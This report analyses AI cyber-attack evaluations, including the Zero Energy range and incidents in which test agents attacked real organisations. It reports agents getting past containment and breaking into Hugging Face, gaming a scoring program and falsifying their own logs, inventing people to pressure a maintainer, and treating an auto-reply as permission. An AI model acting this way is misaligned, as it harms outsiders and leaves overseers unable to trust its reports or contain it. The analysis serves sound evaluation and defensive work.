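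According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to last much longer. The two strongest models saturated Zero Energy as a pass-or-fail test on its first use, so only time and cost still separate them.

### How Zero Energy differs from a company

Zero Energy is more realistic than The Last Ones, but AISI lists many remaining differences from a working company. They do not all push the score the same way:

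| Feature of the test | Likely effect on a model's success |
|---|---|
| No security team, human or AI, to respond | Raises it |
| Unintended access to internal systems | Raises it |
| A Windows feature that protects stored login details switched off | Raises it |
| No security updates from September 2026 onwards | Raises it |
| No real users or leftover old systems | Probably lowers it |
| No internet access for the model | Probably lowers it |
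| No human guidance and a limited budget | Lowers it |
| Small network with no cloud services | Could do either |

AISI switched off the Windows protection because it did not work well with the software that simulates the machines. This problem is common in ranges built from virtual machines, where a defence that companies can use may not run. Installing the missing updates would have closed some known holes, as it would for a real company. It is uncertain how much either change helped the models, since they might have found another way.

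The effect of network size is harder to judge. A small network has fewer weaknesses to exploit, but an agent also wastes less time on machines that lead nowhere. *RangeFactory*'s matched comparison suggests that a larger network alone would not have protected Zero Energy, but the extra machines in that comparison were mostly distractions. In a real company, extra machines can also give an attacker a way in.

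Cloud services change the kind of attack as well as its difficulty. Many companies let a cloud provider check their employees' logins, and AISI says it is unusual today for a company to keep its network entirely on its own premises. An attacker might find the provider's systems harder to break into, or might need only one employee's cloud password. Zero Energy provides no evidence on which of these is more common.

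AISI also tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. These safeguards normally make a model refuse or limit help with hacking, so an ordinary customer may get much less out of the models than AISI did. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it did so over four days in mid-November, using a version that was not yet public. OpenAI then launched the model with tighter safeguards and reserved a more permissive version for approved security users.

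### The set-up error

AISI meant the models to start outside the network, take over an externally facing machine, and work inwards. But a mistake in the range's router settings let them reach protected internal services, including the servers that check logins, directly from their starting machine. They still had no login details. AISI treats the runs as if the attacker already had a foothold in the network.

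The results do not show that either Astra model can break into a network like this one from outside, because the models could skip that stage. For the same reason, the median times and costs probably understate what a full attack would take. The results also do not show that the network's defences failed as a whole, since the models never had to get past the outer layer.

The chance of completing a full attack is the chance of getting in multiplied by the chance of taking over from there. Zero Energy estimates only the chance of taking over. If that chance is between 78% and 100%, a model with a 10% chance of getting in would complete 8% to 10% of its attacks, and a model with a 90% chance of getting in would complete 70% to 90%.

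Other conclusions still hold. Starting with a foothold but no passwords, both models took control of the research systems by routes that nobody had planted. The models on The Last Ones also started inside the network, so the error makes the starting points of the two ranges more alike. Sol's failures are stronger evidence because it failed even with the extra access, though AISI notes that more time, more tokens or different instructions might have changed Sol's result.

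The error weakens AISI's inference that the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate the models Critical. A model can meet that threshold by devising and carrying out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish. The models did devise new attacks, and parts of the target were hardened, but the runs did not include the start of the attack as AISI had designed it.

The mistake made the test more realistic in one respect, because real companies also have settings that do not match their design documents, and reviewing a design does not reveal these mismatches. But testing whether good defences work requires a network that has them in place. The next version of Zero Energy will have two separate starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside it, so that AISI can measure each stage separately.

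### Twelve successes on one network

A model that succeeds in all of its runs does not necessarily have a true success rate of 100%. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of twelve successes in a row is p¹². Setting this to 5% gives

p = 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78.

If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below 78%, twelve straight successes would happen less than 5% of the time, so 78% is the one-sided 95% lower bound. For GPT-6 Astra's eleven successes, the bound is 76%, or 66% if the interrupted run counts as a failure.

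The gap between Sol and the two Astra models is too large to be luck. Even if Sol had made only three attempts, three failures against GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes would occur by chance only once in 455 such comparisons between equally able models. Ten runs per model were too few to interpret small differences on The Last Ones, but very few runs are needed to distinguish a model that always fails from one that always succeeds.

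These bounds apply only to Zero Energy, with its router error and missing updates. For hardened networks in general, the sample size is the number of networks tested, which is one. With one success in one network, the same formula gives a lower bound of 5%. Even that is generous, because it assumes that AISI picked the network at random from all hardened networks.

More runs would do little to fix this. Twelve more runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would come to about $2,000 at the median cost, while building another network of the same quality could take another five months.

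### What a defender would change

A security team affects the attack through time. The longer an intruder stays, the more chances the team has to notice something and act. Suppose, as an invented example, that defenders have a fixed chance q of stopping the attack in any given hour. An attack that lasts t hours then gets through with probability (1 − q)^t. The table applies this to the two median times on Zero Energy and to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run:

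| Chance of being stopped each hour | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours | 5.3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65% | 86% | 95% |
| 5% | 11% | 45% | 76% |
| 10% | 1% | 20% | 57% |

Both Astra models succeeded in every attempt on the undefended range. If each had a 5% chance of being stopped each hour, the faster one would succeed about four times as often as the other. Testers therefore need to measure speed as part of a model's ability to attack defended networks, though it hardly matters on undefended ones.

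The example leaves out how attackers and defenders react to each other. An agent that tries to stay hidden may work more slowly, which gives defenders more time to find it. Some steps are also much easier to detect than others, and an agent that loses one machine may still control another. The table shows only how quickly an undefended success rate can fall once defenders are present, and real values of q differ greatly between companies.

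A few ranges have included active defenders. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, AI defenders sharply reduced the attackers' success. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, which promotes the company's defensive software, describes how its automated defender closed network ports and changed rules during the attack. The defender stopped every attack in several of the configurations, which the company calls military-grade.

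Such a defender could also be unrealistically strong. On a range with no real users, it can close any port it likes because no one relies on the services it cuts off. Companies cannot so easily give software that much freedom. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports a warning from Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Adding a defender to a range therefore replaces one unrealistic assumption with another unless the defender also has to keep the business running.

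### Evidence on avoiding detection

The absence of a security team in a simulated network would matter less if models could hide well. The little evidence available suggests that their ability to hide has not improved along with their other skills. On Irregular's small tasks in avoiding detection, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 51% and GPT-6 Astra 52%. Yet Astra succeeded more than twice as often as Sol on real products, and it succeeded every time on Zero Energy, where Sol never did.

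Astra's 52% average on evasion tasks could mean that it solves many of them half the time, or that it always solves some and never solves others. According to Irregular, Astra solved 20 of the 22 small challenges at least once. Since it averaged 100% in the other two groups, both unsolved challenges must be evasion tasks. More attempts therefore did not help Astra get past at least some ways of spotting an intruder.

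With so few tasks, Irregular could have missed a real improvement, and it did not include GPT-6.2 Astra in that comparison. Even so, the flat scores are a reason not to assume that a model that attacks better also hides better.

*AgentCyberRange* tested agents against software that blocks attacks and against defences meant to detect them. The agents, all older than Astra, coped better with the blocking. They got past antivirus software but set off honeypots and left warnings in the logs. One possible reason is that an agent that learns by trial and error can see immediately when an attack is blocked and try something else, but may never find out that it has set off a well-designed alarm.

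On Zero Energy, the models got past security software that could block them, but nobody acted on any alerts it may have raised. The models were also not told to avoid detection, so even a full record of the alerts would not show how well they can hide when they try.

Detection tools also vary widely. In AISI's attack on a copy of its own research platform, only the more advanced of two alerting systems detected the autonomous agent. A company with only the basic system would have been about as exposed as an undefended range.

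### A floor for what?

AISI describes the Zero Energy result as "a floor, not a ceiling". Better supporting software, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve on it. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. According to Thesis9, AISI believes the models can probably do more than the results show.

That reading is sound as a statement about the models, because they carried out the research and the attack and so have at least that much ability. It does not give a minimum success rate against a defended company, because a security team could reduce the rate below anything AISI measured. AISI acknowledges that the test does not show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause damage on a live network.

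Sceptics can also point to Irregular, which saw no successful attack by GPT-6 Astra on a fully hardened target. Zero Energy is only a partial counterexample, because it had strong controls but one important Windows protection was off and the outer layer was open. Still, the models did not need a planted path, and good design without monitoring was not enough to stop them.

The NCSC takes a position between these readings. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes the NCSC's warning against taking the results as proof that AI "can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". But the NCSC also thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that the latest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that do not meet the government's security standards. It expects that such attacks would probably be detectable, though KBY Technologies notes that detection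 helps only if somebody responds in time.

The Zero Energy result applies most directly to an organisation that has decent security controls but nobody monitoring them, once an attacker has a foothold. It is much weaker evidence about an organisation with a fast, well-staffed security team, where the relevant measures are how soon the team notices an attack and how soon it acts.

Real attacks do not yet show whether success in a simulated network carries over to a defended one. In November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers exploited no new weaknesses and largely relied on widely available hacking software, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. These incidents show that organisations with familiar weaknesses are at risk.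 They reveal little about how a model as strong as Astra would fare against a good security team, because attackers with cheaper models can profit from easier victims. The NCSC expects open models to reach comparable hacking ability during 2027.

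## Whether realistic tests can be kept from harming outsiders

Real attackers use the internet throughout an attack. They download tools, look up newly published flaws, open accounts under false names and write to the people they want to deceive. They also use whichever model helps them most, including downloadable ones without safeguards. A tester who wants to know what such an attacker could do therefore has good reason to connect the agent to the internet and switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. But then little prevents the agent from attacking somebody outside the test who, unlike the owner of a live target, has not given permission.

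Realistic targets add to the danger because designers give simulated companies plausible names, documents and staff. An agent that reaches a real company's website may not be able to tell at once that it has left the exercise. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had attacked outsiders during hacking tests, and AISI made a similar disclosure in August. AISI had deliberately connected its tests to the internet, Anthropic's were connected by mistake, and OpenAI's agents got past controls meant to keep them offline.

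### AISI's July 2026 incident

AISI was comparing a new range with an existing one in 122 runs across seven models. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, as a capable attacker would, and disabled the developers' cyber classifiers, which detect and block hacking. Both choices were standard in its cyber tests.

AISI found 19 actions directed at real people or organisations, spread across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on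 human vigilance rather than any technical barrier.

AISI gives several reasons why agents went outside the range. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules, but agents also went outside the range in runs where they had adequate instructions. Nobody had told them what they were not allowed to do online. AISI had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and stopped all the runs within about an hour.

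The incident also made the test results harder to interpret. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. Nine runs in 43 is therefore a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way. An agent's failure under the faulty prompt was also weak evidence that it lacked the skill.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by 1 October it had tightened its internet access controls, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests. By then it could resume most of the paused tests. AISI now expects its staff to justify internet access rather than have it granted by default.

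### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the same month, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model on ExploitGym, the benchmark of known flaws in real software. It wanted to measure how well the models could exploit vulnerabilities without the safeguards on its released products. Each run had its own container, and separate network controls were meant to keep the agents off the internet. The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal service that supplied copies of public software packages.

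From 8 July, agents used that service to exchange messages, and some got past the network controls. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They obtained login details, limited internal data and four private collections of code. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion. Earlier, on 27 June, OpenAI's responders had linked unusual network activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run did not need to stop.

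OpenAI invited outside investigators to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had been assigned flaws that could not be exploited, so they looked for ways to trick the scoring program instead. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked, not to steal answers.

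These events undermine the scores. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. They held back because they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the flag. METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented such a check, so a submitted flag would have counted. Some agents also falsified parts of the record of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, so a tester could not fully rely on the logs to identify honest successes.

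The shared messages distort the scores even where no agent cheated. Suppose ten agents work separately on the same task and each has a 10% chance of finding the solution. If they share what they find, all ten will succeed whenever any one does, which happens 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The average score rises from 10% to 65% although no agent has become more skilled, and the ten results amount to a single observation. Removing the runs in which agents cheated would not solve this, because some agents also cooperated on the intended solutions.

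A tester might reasonably want to measure what a large group of cooperating agents can do, since OpenAI warns that attackers may use such groups. METR found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. But OpenAI set out to measure something else, so measuring a group's ability would need a separate test with a known number of agents and a planned way for them to communicate.

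### Anthropic's review

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic later found that the search had missed some transcripts, and a fourth incident was found. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as severe.

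In all four incidents, the prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the model connected. In one exercise, built by Irregular, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web address, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs. In another exercise, Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real machines.

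Anthropic at first thought the models had attacked because they believed the targets were simulated, and described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. It later decided this was too generous to the models. When its researchers showed individual results from the Mythos 5 run to fresh copies of the model, without the preceding history, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue the task, and partly to recklessness.

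AISI tested the same explanation on its own incident. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) restarted the run from just before the attack, with simulated responses in place of the internet, and added more and more statements to the model's notes indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With 16 such statements, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged, when asked, that an attack would harm someone, but it continued the attack in all 25 runs. An explicit instruction not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25. Clear rules help a great deal, but testers cannot rely on the model to keep its own test from harming outsiders.

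### What each restriction costs

Testers can restrict internet access to different degrees, and each choice removes something that a real attacker would have:

| Internet access | What the test loses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Very little realism | The agent can attack anyone |
| Limited to approved services | Tools and information held elsewhere | The agent can misuse an approved service |
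| Mirrored or recorded services | Anything the tester did not save, and replies from real people | A shared or connected mirror can become a way out |
| None | Online research, new tools and outside accounts | A configuration error can leave a connection open |
| Simulated by another model | Proof that an attack would really work | The agent may notice the simulation and act differently |

Cutting off the internet, as AISI's Zero Energy range did, stops agents from looking up walkthroughs that could inflate their scores. But online research is part of hacking, so an offline test cannot measure skills such as GPT-5.6 Sol's use of a newly published bug fix. The tester can install common tools in advance, but an agent may still fail because it cannot download an unusual one.

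A mirror is a local copy of an online service, such as a library of software packages. A recording contains web pages or responses that the tester saved earlier. Either can give every model the same material, which makes a test easier to repeat than one on the live internet. However, a saved copy goes out of date, and an agent cannot use it to write to a stranger and get an answer. A mirror that fetches missing items from the live service stays current but remains connected to the outside. OpenAI's package service had such a connection, and it also let the agents find each other because many runs shared it. Giving each run its own disconnected copy would remove both problems, but it would require more storage and leave the agents with older software.

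Testers could also leave the developers' safeguards on. Anthropic found that the classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents. But a test with the classifiers on measures the protected product, not what an attacker could do with a stolen or unprotected copy. A monitor that blocks only actions directed outside the range would affect the measurement less, since the agent could still attack everything inside the range. Such a monitor has to judge what the agent does, not only its explanations. One monitor Anthropic tried, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated.

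### An internet written by another model

In September 2026, AISI used a simulation instead to test whether GPT-6 Astra would attack outsiders. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave the model difficult hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and the internet appeared to be available. None of Astra's commands actually ran. Another model, usually Claude Opus 5, wrote plausible output for them and played the websites and people that Astra contacted.

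The team ran each of 100 scenarios five times. In 29% of the runs, Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an open-source project outside the exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6%. The team then took the ten scenarios that had provoked this behaviour most often in early tests and added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. The number of complete attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. Such a sentence barely reduces the test's realism, because the tester only wants the model to attack the range anyway.

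The study also found a weakness in the test software's automatic reply. In 82% of runs on those ten scenarios, Astra asked the operator for permission to take a particular action. No operator was present, so the software sent its standard reply, which told the model to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs, Astra treated this as approval. Many automated tests use similar replies, but one that repeated the limits of the exercise would be safer.

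The main difficulty with this method is that models may realise the environment is artificial. In a follow-up with eight models, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, compared with 24% for Sol and less than 10% for the others. A model may attack more freely than it would on the real internet if it thinks its victims are fictional, or hold back if it suspects that its conduct is being tested. Newer Anthropic models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they also recognised the purpose of the test much more often, so the team could not attribute the drop to better behaviour.

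Souly and colleagues still consider Astra's results worrying. The model often called the same target real at one point and simulated at another, and sometimes attacked anyway. Some of the errors it reported in the simulation did not exist. For example, it dismissed a 64-character code as fake because it had miscounted 63 characters. Attacking an outside target also broke the rules of the exercise, even if the target was fictional.

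The method has a more basic limit as a measure of skill, because the model that writes the response to an exploit determines whether the exploit works. Many runs stalled at a simulated check meant to block automated sign-ups, and the simulation, not a real website, determined how hard that check was. The method is much better suited to studying what models would attempt, which is how AISI used it. Testers who want evidence of both skill and behavior could run the target network on real machines and simulate only the internet around it, so that exploits inside the network would still be tested against real software.

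### Incidents as evidence of ability

Some commentators treat the incidents as evidence of what models can do. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes the break-in as a sign that models are getting better at complex, multi-step attacks. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the US think tank CSIS, calls it a "full-stack example" of dangerous capability combined with loss of control. The usual complaint about artificial targets does not apply, because no test designer had prepared Hugging Face as a target or planted a route into it.

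The incidents also provide evidence about detection, which simulated networks mostly have not. Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion within days, and an open-source maintainer caught AISI's most serious case, but the first two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the attacks on them.

A single successful attack shows that an attack is possible, but calculating a success rate also requires a count of the attempts. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into one company with basic techniques. That is one success in one run, or one in about 9,000 targets, and neither figure estimates the chance that the model would break into a company that someone else chose. At Hugging Face, hundreds of agents pooled their work against a single organisation. Testers also found these cases by searching for agents that had gone outside their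 tests, which is a poor way to sample ordinary attacks. AISI says it cannot tell how likely such behaviour is in other conditions.

One incident can also give the wrong impression of how a model usually behaves. In the case with 9,000 targets, the model stopped once it recognised that the company was real, and Anthropic at first found this encouraging. When Anthropic's researchers later reran parts of the incident, the model continued the attack most of the time.

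Rerunning or simulating a test can produce a rate of harmful behavior, but that rate depends heavily on the scenario. In Anthropic's recreation of a misconfigured test, Claude Opus 5 took seriously harmful actions about 30% of the time. In AISI's 100 scenarios, the same model tried to deliver malicious code in 1% of runs. The two groups counted different actions in different situations, and neither figure measures how often the model would attack outsiders in a real test with an open connection.
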